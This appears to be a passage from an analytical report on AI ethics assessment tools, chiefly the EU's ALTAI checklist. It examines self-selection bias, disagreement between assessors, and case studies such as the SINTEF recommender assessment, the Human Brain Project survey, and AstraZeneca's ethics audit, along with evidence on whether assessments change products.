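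Self-selection can make a useless tool look effective. Suppose 1,000 companies build AI, and 300 are careful while 700 are careless. Before releasing a product, 80% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones test it for bias. A voluntary checklist then comes out and has no effect on anyone's testing. It appeals more to careful companies, so 40% of them complete it, compared with 10% of the careless ones.

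| | Completed the checklist | Did not complete it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful companies | 120 | 180 |
| Careless companies | 70 | 630 |
| All companies | 190 | 810 |
| Companies that test for bias | 117 (62%) | 333 (41%) |

Among companies that use the checklist, 62% test for bias, compared with 41% of those that don't. The whole gap exists because a larger share of the users are careful companies, and the checklist itself changed nothing.

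Self-selection also distorts the uptake figure. Suppose a researcher surveys all 1,000 companies in this example, where the true uptake is 19%. If half of the careful companies reply but only a tenth of the careless ones do, the researcher receives 220 replies, 67 of them from users, and reports an uptake of 30%.

The bias would disappear if the researcher compared careful users with careful non-users, since 80% of both groups test their products. But outsiders can't easily observe how careful a company was before it started using the checklist, and company size, which is easier to measure, is a poor substitute.

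The bias can also make companies that use a checklist look worse than those that don't, even when the checklist helps, if it is mainly companies in trouble that adopt one. Deng and colleagues found that in the earlier studies, developers who tested for fairness often did so only after a public incident.

The Commission gave all applicants the same guide. If it had encouraged only some of them to use ALTAI, ideally chosen at random, the comparison could have been fairer, because pressure from a funder leads some organisations to use a tool they would not have chosen themselves.

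## How accurately organisations answer the questions

An organisation can complete the list and still answer it wrongly. Checking the answers directly means comparing them with the system itself, which requires access to its code, data and test results. None of the ALTAI exercises in this section made that comparison. Some evidence comes instead from inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different assessors of the same system give the same answers. Assessors who agree may all be mistaken, but if a question has a correct answer, wide disagreement shows that some of the answers are inaccurate. If one person scores such a requirement at 0 and another at 4, at least one of them is off by two points or more.

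### Four assessments of one product recommender

The Norwegian marketplace for used goods assessed its own product recommender, and Tokas and colleagues, three researchers at the institute SINTEF, each assessed it too. Between them, the researchers had expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They studied the list together, did separate trial runs on the questions about human agency, and discussed what had confused them. Then each completed the full list alone. Few organisations would prepare this thoroughly, and the preparation should have made the three sets of answers more alike.

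The table gives approximate scores, from 0 to 4, for five of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0 | 3 | Below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Low to middling | 3 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Accountability | Low to middling | 3 | 3 | 1 to 1.5 |
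| Technical robustness and safety | Low | 1.5 | Low | 1 to 1.5 |

On privacy, Analyst 1 gave a moderate score, Analyst 2 about 3 and the company about 4. On human agency, the company's score was again between 1 and 1.5, about half Analyst 2's.

The transparency scores ranged from 0 to 4, the entire scale, and the highest and lowest fairness scores were about 3 points apart. If four people each picked a whole number from 0 to 4 at random, the highest and lowest would be 2.9 points apart on average. The assessors were not picking at random, but a reader who saw only one of the four diagrams would have learned very little about how transparent or fair the recommender is.

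Differences in strictness can't explain all of this. If one analyst were only stricter than another, their scores would differ, but both would still score the same requirement lowest. Analyst 1 would have worked first on transparency and fairness, Analyst 2 on robustness, and Analyst 3 on fairness. The company would not have worked on transparency, although Analyst 1 scored it at zero. All four came close to agreeing only that technical robustness deserved a low score.

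The four analysts had no full description of the system's architecture, no documentation of its training data, and no results from bias or security tests. The company's senior staff could not answer several questions about the system's internals either. The technical lead explained that the company had bought standard products rather than developing a model. Tokas and colleagues chose not to ask the supplier for its documents, because they wanted to test the list under the conditions AI buyers usually face.

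The company scored itself at about 4 for transparency, even though nobody in the study could see how the recommender arrives at its suggestions. The requirement also covers what a company tells its users, which the employees did know. The analysts may have given more weight to how the recommender works.

The web tool has no "don't know" option, so assessors who didn't know an answer had to guess. For example, if two people don't know whether anyone has tested the recommender for bias, one might answer "no" because she has seen no test, while the other answers "yes" because a reputable supplier has presumably run one. Their scores would differ even though they agree about everything they know, and a reader of the scores couldn't tell a guess from a finding. Tokas and colleagues themselves could read Analyst 1's low scores as either a poor opinion of the system or uncertainty about it.

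In its official instructions, the High-Level Expert Group on AI advises users who do not know how to address a question, and who find no help on its forum, to seek outside counsel. This helps when the user does not understand the question, but it is less useful when the answer is in a supplier's files, because a consultant has no more right to see those than the customer has.

When asked whether the analysis had been useful for evaluating the recommender and would affect the service in future, the company answered "Very little useful." It felt that the questions were meant for firms that develop their own algorithms or build their core product on AI. Its only other published comment was that the method was very thorough. The two comments are compatible, since a thorough list of questions can still be mostly irrelevant to a particular company.

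### How the Human Brain Project went from 115 answers to 14

The Human Brain Project was an EU-funded neuroscience programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 with more than 100 partners. It had one assessor for each of many systems, whereas the SINTEF exercise had four assessments of one system. After an ethics review in January 2021, the project had to explain how the AI it used or developed met the criteria for trustworthiness. Its ethics team turned ALTAI into an online survey, with some changes to the questions, and sent it to every part of the project that autumn.

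The team received 129 responses and analysed the 115 for which it had consent for research use. Before the ethical questions, respondents answered two screening questions. They first read a definition of AI and said whether they used or developed any. Those who did then said whether their system was "significant", meaning that its design involved interacting with humans in a way that might affect individuals or society.

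| Outcome | Respondents | Share of the 115 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not work with AI | 75 | 65% |
| Worked with AI, but not a significant system | 26 | 23% |
| Went on to the ethical questions | 14 | 12% |

Of the 40 people who worked with AI, only 14 (35%) answered any question about its ethics. Much of this screening was surely right, since a neuroscientist who uses no AI has nothing to assess. But each respondent answered both screening questions alone, nobody checked the answers, and a "no" to either question ended the survey. The ethics team knew from earlier work that people in the project disagreed about which of its activities counted as AI, and in this survey researchers were again unsure whether the definition covered their work.

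Even a low error rate at this stage could exclude many of the systems that should be assessed. If one in ten of the 101 people who dropped out had misjudged their own work, about ten more should have continued, besides the 14 who did. These mistakes would also be harder to notice than a bad answer, because a system that is never assessed has no low score for anyone to question.

The 14 who continued recognised risks. Eight thought that faults, attacks or misuse could make their system harmful, eight thought that low accuracy could have bad consequences, and six saw a possibility of misuse. Their answers about what they were doing to address these risks were weaker.

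Several respondents passed the risk to the user. One with a clinical application described the system's diagnosis as one more piece of information, which the medical team could consider or ignore. Another relied on clinicians to make the final decision. One respondent, when asked how they protected human autonomy, pointed to the service agreement that outside researchers accept when they open an account.

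Others left the issues for later. A platform provider replied that effects on autonomy depended on the application, and that very few users yet had applications where this mattered. Another respondent, whose system was not accessible to people with different abilities, said it was too far from being a product for this to be a concern. One of the four respondents without an ethical oversight mechanism said there were no ethical concerns because the team was only training a neural network.

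Some answers about the future are reasonable, because nobody can test the menus of a product that does not exist, and the accessibility question assumes a finished design. One respondent said that a robot arm might move outside its intended range, so the developers planned a way to shut it down before it injured anyone. That answer is also about the future, but it names a hazard and a remedy, and somebody could later check whether the shut-down exists.

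Other answers were evasive. Four respondents acknowledged that their training data might be biased or lack diversity. One of them accurately traced the bias to the regions where the data came from, but in the next sentence denied that this raised any issue of diversity or discrimination.

The survey departed from the experts' instructions in ways that probably made the answers worse. Individuals completed it alone rather than in the recommended team, and the project did no separate fundamental rights impact assessment beforehand. Fourteen people from one research project also can't represent companies in general. The format is still a natural choice for a large organisation, because sending a form to 115 people is much easier than arranging 115 meetings.

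### Risks that belong to somebody else

Engineers in the car industry also left questions to others, often with good reason. In their exercise with the emergency brake SMIRK, Borg and colleagues judged the accessibility questions not applicable, because the carmaker designs what the driver sees and hears. They expected the carmaker to explain the system's benefits and limits to customers, and to decide how to tell drivers when the brake was ready to intervene. They judged all the questions on society and the environment too broad for a supplier of driver-assistance systems.

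Their reason for setting aside redress is less convincing. They argued that the driver remains ultimately responsible, so the supplier need not provide a remedy for people the system harms. Yet their safety analysis found that the main danger was braking for a pedestrian who is not there, which could cause a rear-end collision. Because SMIRK brakes without the driver's input, someone in the car behind might reasonably question why that driver should be responsible for the collision.

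The supplier in this exercise, "Company X", was fictional. It trains all its employees in fairness, holds a certificate for privacy management and logs every access to sensitive data, but a fictional company can claim these practices without having to carry them out. Borg and colleagues were open about this, and their purpose was to find out whether the questions suit the industry. Their conclusion that SMIRK could comply with ALTAI is about a plan, so it can't show how accurately a real supplier, with a budget and a delivery date, would report what it had done.

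In healthcare, the clinician is usually left to manage a risk. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* describes a session in which academics in law, biomedical engineering and computer science applied the list to a proposed tool for the early detection of melanoma, a skin cancer. On human agency, they answered that there was no risk of over-reliance, because the tool only does pre-screening and a clinician makes the diagnosis. That contradicts the transparency entry in the same table, which cites evidence that faulty AI can mislead both experienced and inexperienced clinicians, and that lay users tend to follow a wrong suggestion.

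The pre-screening argument has another gap. Patients would use the tool on a smartphone, and those it wrongly reassures may never see the clinician who is supposed to catch the mistake. Melanoma can progress from its earliest stage to its latest in 8 to 12 months. The group recognised this danger and suggested forwarding doubtful cases to a clinician, but that would not catch wrong results the tool gives with high confidence.

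Some of the session's other answers had little content. The group gave identical answers on social impact and on society and democracy, writing that the system contributes to the purposes of "P5 medicine", the group's name for care that is predictive, preventive, personalised, participatory and attentive to psychology.

The voice assistant in the Whirlpool factory shows a different kind of error, in which people may have dismissed low scores too quickly. The researchers suspected that unsuitable questions had caused its low scores on human agency and societal well-being, which had triggered no recommendations. But *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports that users in workshops worried about an assistant that always suggests the next step. They thought it could make workers passive, and that the factory might end up with "experts"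 who could not do the job without it. The list covers both concerns, with over-reliance under human agency and effects on skills under societal well-being. The low scores may therefore have been right, and the fault may have been that they triggered no recommendations.

ADR Association's *Application of the ALTAI tool* also presents responses to the list from operators of critical infrastructure in power grids, railways and air traffic management. Differences between their answers would be weak evidence about inter-rater agreement, because the systems differ as well as the people answering.

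*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) covers the same three sectors and concludes that ALTAI needs further specialisation for critical systems. In air traffic, for example, some planning tools work up to seven days ahead, which leaves people ample time to review a recommendation, while others support controllers when aircraft are already in the air. Operators of both kinds of tool could truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether a human can overrule the system, but the controller may have only moments to do so.

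### Four sources of error

These exercises point to four reasons why an answer may be wrong or uninformative: the question is vague, suppliers have not provided the necessary information, the answer depends on a value judgement, or the organisation benefits from a good score. These problems need different remedies. For example, clearer wording does not help an organisation that lacks its supplier's test results, and even with those results it would still have to judge what counts as fair.

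The experts removed many vague adjectives from the questions after the pilot, but some remained. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* identifies phrases such as "an adequate working definition of fairness" and recommends having an independent adviser interpret them. Borg and colleagues complained that the list asks for a definition of fairness without offering any to choose from.

A question can also be so general that a truthful answer conveys almost nothing. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022) guided teams through assessments of systems such as facial recognition and social media analysis. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, they report that such questions often failed to bring out specific problems. One ALTAI question is whether the organisation considered the privacy implications of its data, and a team that discussed privacy for five minutes can honestly answer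 "yes". The researchers had more success mapping where the data came from and where it went, which might reveal, for example, that the team had collected public posts from the internet when fewer people objected to this.

People who answer carefully and honestly may still get answers wrong because they lack information from the supplier. The marketplace is the clearest case, and its problem must be common, since many organisations buy AI rather than build it. Ordinary care does not help much here, but a contract that obliges the supplier to hand over documentation might.

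Some questions call for value judgements, so people who understand the question and have the same data can still answer differently. Suppose an emergency brake detects 99% of adult pedestrians and 97% of children. One engineer calls it unfair because the rates differ, while another calls it fair because both rates exceed the specified minimum of 95%. They disagree about what fairness requires. Tokas and colleagues expect such disagreements about fairness and societal well-being to persist however much information people have. They argue that questions about technical robustness, by contrast, have answers that somebody could verify in principle.

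Their scores partly fit that view, since the four assessments agreed most closely on robustness. But none of the assessors had the documents needed to verify anything, so they may have agreed on a low score because they all lacked evidence. In that case, their agreement would be weak evidence about how robust the recommender is.

A company that assesses its own product has a reason to be generous, and the marketplace did give itself the highest transparency score of the four. It also gave itself about 4 on privacy, but only about 1 to 1.5 on each of the other five requirements. Its seven scores average about 2.0, compared with about 2.8 for Analyst 2, who had no stake in the result. This is weak evidence that companies generally score themselves honestly, because the study kept the company's name confidential. The temptation to inflate the scores would be stronger if a customer or a funder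 were going to read them.

The SINTEF study can only partly separate these sources. The three analysts had roughly the same information and no commercial interest in the outcome, yet their transparency scores ranged from 0 to 3. Self-interest and privileged access cannot explain that range, which leaves some mixture of unclear wording, differing values and different guesses about facts that none of them had. All four sources could contribute to the gap between the analysts and the company. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate missing information from ambiguous questions and differences in values.

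It is even harder to tell why respondents in the Human Brain Project answered as they did, because only one person assessed each system. A respondent who wrote that clinicians would make the final decision might have considered the question carefully, misunderstood it, or wanted to finish the form. The melanoma session, the factory and the emergency brake each produced a single agreed assessment, so they don't show how far another group's assessment would have differed.

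A better study would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could recruit forty assessors for one system and give half of them the supplier's full documentation. If that half agreed with each other much more closely than the rest did, missing information would be the main problem. To measure the effect of wording, researchers could also give half of each group a version of the list with definitions and worked examples. Any disagreement left among assessors who had both the documentation and the clearer list would mostly reflect differences in values. To detect self-interest, researchers could ask several companies to assess their own products and tell half the companies in advance that the scores would become public.

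### What happens when experts do the assessment

Teams of specialists should do better if the main problem is that busy employees lack expertise. Z-Inspection is a voluntary process in which outside experts and the organisation responsible for an AI system assess it together, using the same seven requirements as ALTAI. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) reports on five such assessments, four in healthcare and one of a system that monitors heathland from satellite images.

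The process starts with a team, ideally of 10 to 20 people including doctors, engineers, lawyers and ethicists, working through realistic situations in which people would use the system. The organisation must support its claims with evidence. The team then splits into groups by profession, and each group reports the problems it sees in its own words. Once the reports are written, the experts match each problem to the requirements it conflicts with.

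The experts had trouble agreeing at this last step, assigning issues to requirements. In the largest case, more than 40 experts examined a system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients from medical images and identified over 50 issues. The groups assigned similar issues to "vastly different" requirements. A single issue can plausibly fall under several requirements. For example, the experts linked the system's lack of transparency to human agency and technical robustness as well as to transparency itself. Sorting the issues by requirement did not work, so Vetter and colleagues built a language-processing tool to find similar descriptions, then settled the final list by consensus.

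These groups worked within one assessment rather than each repeating the whole process, so the case does not measure how closely two Z-Inspections of the same system would agree. It does show that specialists who read the same guidelines can file the same problem under different headings. ALTAI avoids some of this because its questions are already sorted by requirement. But the experts' difficulty suggests that the requirements overlap, whereas a diagram with one spoke per requirement presents them as separate quantities, like height and weight. Borg and colleagues similarly complained that most of ALTAI's accountability questions overlapped with those on safety or transparency.

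Outside experts also have to rely on what the organisation tells them. Vetter and colleagues observed that organisations tended to control how their system's effects on people were described, and they warn that an organisation could withhold information to avoid a bad result. They responded by asking for verifiable claims and keeping outside vendors off the assessment team. But the experts were unpaid volunteers and could not carry out code reviews or security tests that might have been desirable. Z-Inspection therefore protects against self-interested answers better than a web form does, but much less well than an external audit with full access would.

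The process is most useful for how it handles disagreement. During the design of a tool to help dermatologists recognise malignant skin lesions, experts held conflicting but well-supported views. The process exposed the conflict, and the developers reconsidered and refined the tool's main goal. Two employees completing ALTAI together would probably have settled on one answer and moved to the next question.

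### The reply that the list was never a measuring instrument

The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes the results as "solely meant" to help an organisation identify areas for improvement. Defenders of the list can therefore fairly argue that low inter-rater agreement is not a failure. If an engineer scores transparency at 3 and a lawyer scores it at 0, the difference shows them an issue to discuss.

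People who have used the list tend to find it useful for discussion. Tokas and colleagues treat the diagrams as prompts for discussion rather than objective measurements. They found that the process improved their shared understanding of the recommender and revealed concerns. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* describes the melanoma session as valuable for "semantic alignment", meaning that lawyers and engineers learned what the others meant by the same words. Gavornik and colleagues had more success using the questions as a basis for moral deliberation than relying on the tool's recommendations.

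The reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to rank products by their ALTAI scores. It is a weaker defence of how organisations actually use the list, because a discussion needs at least two people who may disagree. The respondents in the Human Brain Project answered alone. In the SHAPES project, one coordinator filled in the tool for each pilot. The marketplace's two employees submitted one joint set of answers. The striking disagreements appeared only because three researchers had assessed the same system for a study.

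Finding areas for improvement also takes some accuracy. An organisation doesn't need exact scores, but it does need to know roughly whether transparency or robustness is the bigger problem. The four assessments of the recommender disagreed even on that. A company with only Analyst 2's diagram would have worked on robustness, while one with only Analyst 1's might have spent the same money on transparency.

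The tool's design does not encourage discussion either. It produces numbers on a diagram, which look like measurements, and has no good way to record uncertainty or the assumptions behind an answer. Tokas and colleagues recommend adding ways to record both, and linking each of the tool's recommendations to the answers that triggered it.

Two or three people with different jobs in an organisation could complete the current version of the list separately, write "don't know" in the margin where needed, and meet only to discuss the questions they answered differently. They could then ask the supplier about the questions they had marked. This would take a few extra hours and give the company the part of the SINTEF exercise that the researchers found valuable.

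## Whether completing an assessment changes products and decisions

An organisation can answer every question accurately and then carry on as before. Evidence that an assessment made a difference comes in several strengths, from weakest to strongest:

1. People report that the assessment made them more aware of a problem.
2. The organisation writes or changes a document, such as a policy, a disclaimer or a list of recommendations.
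3. Developers change the system.
4. Managers delay or cancel a launch because of what the assessment found.
5. The system does less harm.

Suppose a company's hiring software ranks women too low. After an assessment, the engineers may talk more about bias, the company may publish a fairness policy, and somebody may retrain the model. Women who apply for jobs benefit only if the new model ranks them more fairly, and somebody has to measure whether it does. This order of outcomes, from talk to fairer treatment, is only rough, because a company that fixes its model early has no reason to delay the launch. The company might also have made any of these changes without the assessment.

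### What changed in the SHAPES pilots

SHAPES ran seven pilots of health technology for older people, and Rajamäki and colleagues included three of them in their study of ALTAI. The other four had not yet obtained ethics approval or did not complete every phase of the study. After the coordinators filled in the list, the researchers held an online workshop for each pilot, where developers and healthcare providers discussed the results.

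The tool gave the three pilots 43 recommendations on diversity and fairness and 11 on society and the environment. It advised all three to reduce their system's environmental impact and to enter competitions for AI that tackles environmental problems, which was odd advice for the team building a fall detector. That team also received five recommendations on technical robustness, covering attacks, failures and continued monitoring. These were more relevant, because an older person might lie on the floor for hours if the detector missed a fall. The other two pilots received no recommendations on robustness, although one of them monitored patients' hearts.

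Rajamäki and colleagues report no changes to any of the three systems as a result of the assessment. It led instead to a new list of 50 recommendations, which the partners wrote because they had found the tool's own recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply. They wanted the list to help developers decide how urgently to act, but they did not rank the items or say who should carry them out. Some items are as broad as anything in ALTAI, such as the advice to "implement fair AI systems". The developers may have changed their products later, but the study did not include a follow-up.

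The partners still called ALTAI reliable and easy to use, and thought its recommendations could help an organisation plan improvements. People can therefore be satisfied with an assessment that has not yet improved anything, and this is a reason to give little weight to reported awareness.

Rajamäki and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of action. It was hard to convince companies that supply AI tools to address the findings fully, which the researchers linked to a lack of regulation. Some recommendations also needed to be part of the design from the start, and a team already testing its product on patients can't easily go back to that stage.

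Two assessments from 2026 had similarly modest results. One led to a disclaimer on the dental tool AgeX, and the Norwegian marketplace found its assessment of little use.

### The AstraZeneca audit

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca published principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020. In the last quarter of 2021, it hired outside auditors to check how well its business areas had adopted them, which went much further than filling in a form. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people.

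The auditors examined the company's general procedures and looked more closely at selected AI projects. They questioned staff and read documents, but did not test any AI model, inspect its code or check its outputs. One participant was surprised by this and couldn't see what the exercise had to do with AI.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, a little more than one person's working year. AstraZeneca had also employed about four people full-time on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A company with 76,000 employees can easily spare this much staff time, but for a ten-person start-up the audit alone would take more than a tenth of everyone's time for a year.

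Mökander and Floridi found that the audit sped up change inside the company, some of it before the auditors arrived. Managers who knew the auditors were coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas had a reason to set up procedures they could show. This is an advantage over a confidential self-assessment, which involves no visit from auditors. However, one interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was taking too much attention away from the purpose behind it.

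AstraZeneca also wrote a compliance document and an online playbook, set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI, and started an internal advice service. It launched these alongside the audit, so they did not result from it. The guidance was slow to reach staff. AstraZeneca took more than six months to agree on its principles and another year to embed them, and when the auditors came, parts of the company still didn't know about the compliance document.

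Some managers denied that they were doing AI at all, since they used statistical methods that had long been standard in the industry. The playbook settled this question with examples that managers can apply without first deciding what AI is. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis falls outside the company's AI rules, but an automated test that assigns patients to different arms of a clinical trial falls within them.

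The evidence reaches the second level on the scale because it shows new procedures and more discussion of the principles. Mökander and Floridi chose not to measure the audit's effects on AI systems, and they had no similar unaudited company for comparison. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate. They disclose this and are frank about the audit's limits, so the funding is a reason to treat the positive findings with some caution, but not to dismiss them.

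They also describe how an audit could make things worse. AstraZeneca's staff could not always get the data that outside suppliers had used to train their systems. If a company checks its own projects more strictly than the systems it buys, managers have a reason to move the riskiest work to a supplier. The company's record would then improve, but patients would face the same risk.

### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

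An experiment can separate a tool's effect from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran one with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The ACM is an association for people who work in computing, and its code is meant to guide their ethical decisions.

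McNamara and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then read 11 scenarios, most based on questions real developers had posted online. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

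The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). Among students, 5 of the 29 who had seen it (17%) were willing, compared with 7 of the 34 who had not (21%).

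Each group had only about 50 professionals, so their answers would have to differ by almost 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, even before correcting for the 11 scenarios tested. In the scenario about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the actions, compared with 46% of those who did not see it. A real effect of that size would have mattered, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect, but a modest one remains possible.

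The experiment also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. Deadlines and managers at work might make a code even less effective, or might make it more useful by giving developers a reason to refuse an order. Reading a code is a weaker exercise than completing an assessment, because readers don't have to answer questions about their own systems. The experiment mainly casts doubt on the idea that reminding people of principles is enough to make them behave better.

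None of the 19 students who brought up the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than a code does. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

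### When a tool changes the system for the worse

Engineers can also use fairness toolkits, software that measures how differently a model treats groups of people and offers methods for reducing the differences. A toolkit works directly on the model, so it should have a better chance of changing a product than a list of questions. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Their task was to build a model that predicts which students in Portuguese secondary schools need extra tutoring.

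Nine of the 11 assumed that a student's sex was sensitive information, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such information. This often fails, because a model can learn the same pattern from other facts that differ between boys and girls. None of the seven considered this.

The toolkits also influenced which problem people solved. Seven participants started with models that predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to models that sort students into categories, because the toolkits supported these better. A model that predicts only "pass" or "fail" doesn't distinguish a student just below the pass mark from one far below it, and a school with few tutors needs that distinction. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine the type of model.

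Most participants then copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to work out what the choice of fairness measure might imply. They had limited time and had never used a fairness toolkit, so more experienced users might do better. But participants expected to work the same way in their jobs. In the accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

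This study recorded changes to systems, but only in an exercise, and some probably made the models less useful or failed to make them fairer. Anyone counting the changes that follow an assessment should therefore also check whether those changes helped.

### Timing and workflow

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners what would make a checklist useful to them. They worked with 48 people from 12 technology companies, first in 14 interviews and then in workshops where participants revised a draft checklist. Participants stuck coloured dots on the items their team would find especially easy or difficult, and wrote suggestions on notes beside them.

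The draft listed six to fourteen items for each of six stages in a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch. ALTAI instead groups its questions by ethical requirement, so a team has to work out which ones to ask before collecting data and which before launching.

The timing of an assessment matters because fixes become more expensive as work proceeds. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in testing than in design. For example, a team that learns in its first month that its training data contain few older patients can collect more data from them. If it learns this a week before launch, it must either delay the launch or ship a product that may work badly for those patients, and it may be tempted to add a disclaimer instead of fixing the problem.

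Asking questions early is not enough, however, because some problems appear only in use. The environment may change after launch, or users may rely on the system in ways nobody expected. A team that completes an assessment only once will miss these problems, whenever it does so. Most of the practitioners Baldassarre and colleagues interviewed lacked tools for the late stages of development.

Madaio and colleagues found that fairness work usually depended on a few passionate individuals rather than a regular process. Practitioners thought a checklist could give these people more authority and make their efforts routine, if it fitted the team's existing work and the company's culture supported it. These are informed expectations, but the researchers did not test whether the finished checklist improved a product. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research, so they had a good view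 of industry practice, but their employer had an interest in the subject.

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) concludes from several earlier studies that people may not use a tool properly if it doesn't fit their organisation's regular processes, and adds that it must also fit the organisation's incentives. Such processes were rare in Deng and colleagues' survey on toolkits, where only 5 of 31 respondents said that their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 didn't know.

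### Who can stop a launch, and who gets the credit

A team may discover a serious problem early enough and still lack the power to act on it. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Most often, these organisations acted only under outside pressure from bad publicity or regulation. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, found out.

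Eleven of the 26 did this work in addition to their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble describing it in their performance reviews. An engineer who spends a month finding that a model is biased may therefore have less to report in her review than a colleague who spent the month adding a feature, and she may also have delayed that colleague's launch.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe similar pressures in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. The companies organised work around product launches and rewarded measurable results, which put ethics staff at a disadvantage because harm that never happens can't be counted. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to influence product teams. Raising problems was personally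 risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop during a machine learning conference, where participants recommended letting people at several levels of an organisation veto a project. If an ethics team has a veto, the product manager has to fix the problem or persuade the team that it is tolerable. Otherwise, the team has to persuade the manager, who may lose a bonus if the launch slips. The workshop's participants were already interested in responsible AI, and they were proposing the veto rather than reporting how well it had worked.

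A veto can also do harm. A cautious reviewer could block a useful medical tool over a minor flaw, and the patients it would have helped might never know. AstraZeneca limits this danger by sending only high-risk uses to its review board, although Mökander and Floridi do not report whether the board ever stopped a project.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Those who lacked resources for fairness work often attached it to existing requirements, such as privacy assessments. This raises fairness with people who have to take part in those reviews. Practitioners worried that this approach could also compromise the fairness work. Privacy reviewers may establish that a company collected its data properly without asking whether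 the model treats people fairly.

Legal duties seem to be a strong motive more generally. Practitioners in Baldassarre and colleagues' study agreed most with two reasons for caring about trustworthy AI, which were avoiding legal violations and improving the product's overall quality. A voluntary checklist has to rely mostly on practitioners' desire to improve quality.

### When ticking boxes replaces judgement

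Most AI ethics checklists ask yes-or-no questions. Madaio and colleagues object that this makes a complicated decision look like simple compliance. A tick beside "have we tested for bias?" may end a discussion that would otherwise have continued, in which case the checklist has done some harm because the team feels entitled to stop worrying.

Airline pilots also misused checklists, though for much simpler tasks. Madaio and colleagues recount that pilots skipped items or bundled several together when they thought other checks had covered them, and so missed critical actions. This misuse contributed to a series of airline crashes in the 1980s. Researchers who studied the problem recommended adapting each checklist to the airline and having the co-pilot read each item aloud while the pilot confirmed it.

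AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using a fixed yes-or-no list. Auditors can notice evasive answers in a conversation, which they can't rely on a web form to detect. One auditor said the useful information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions".

Another remedy is to let each team adapt the list. Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how practitioners might do this with a fairness checklist, because general-purpose tools often lack the detail a particular team needs. A team that rewrites a question about "affected groups" to name the patients in its trial will probably think harder about them. But it can also delete the question it least wants to answer, so someone outside the team should see what it removed.

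Ticking boxes is still useful because busy people forget obvious steps, and a reminder to check whether anyone can switch the system off takes almost no effort. It is most dangerous for questions such as what counts as fair, where the answer depends on judgement and a tick doesn't show how the team reached it.

### Which levels the evidence reaches

The table places the main studies on the scale from the start of this section.

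| Study | Who or what it covered | Comparison group | Strongest change recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajamäki and colleagues, SHAPES | Three health pilots | No | A document: the rewritten recommendations |
| AgeX developers | One dental imaging system | No | A disclaimer in the software |
| Mökander and Floridi, AstraZeneca | One company | No | New procedures and more discussion |
| McNamara and colleagues, code of ethics | 168 students and professionals | Yes, random | No significant change in intended decisions |
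| Deng and colleagues, fairness toolkits | 11 practitioners | No | Changed models, in an exercise |
| Madaio and colleagues, fairness checklist | 48 practitioners | No | Reported expectations only |
| Rakova and colleagues, company staff | 26 practitioners | No | Reported changes in organisations |

None of these studies documents a launch that managers delayed or cancelled because of an assessment, and none measures harm. In the closest case, people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues described volunteers investigating possible bias in models being prepared for release. In several companies, the results led to a full-time team for responsible AI. That is an important change, but to the organisation rather than to a product, and it came from investigations that nobody had asked the volunteers to do.

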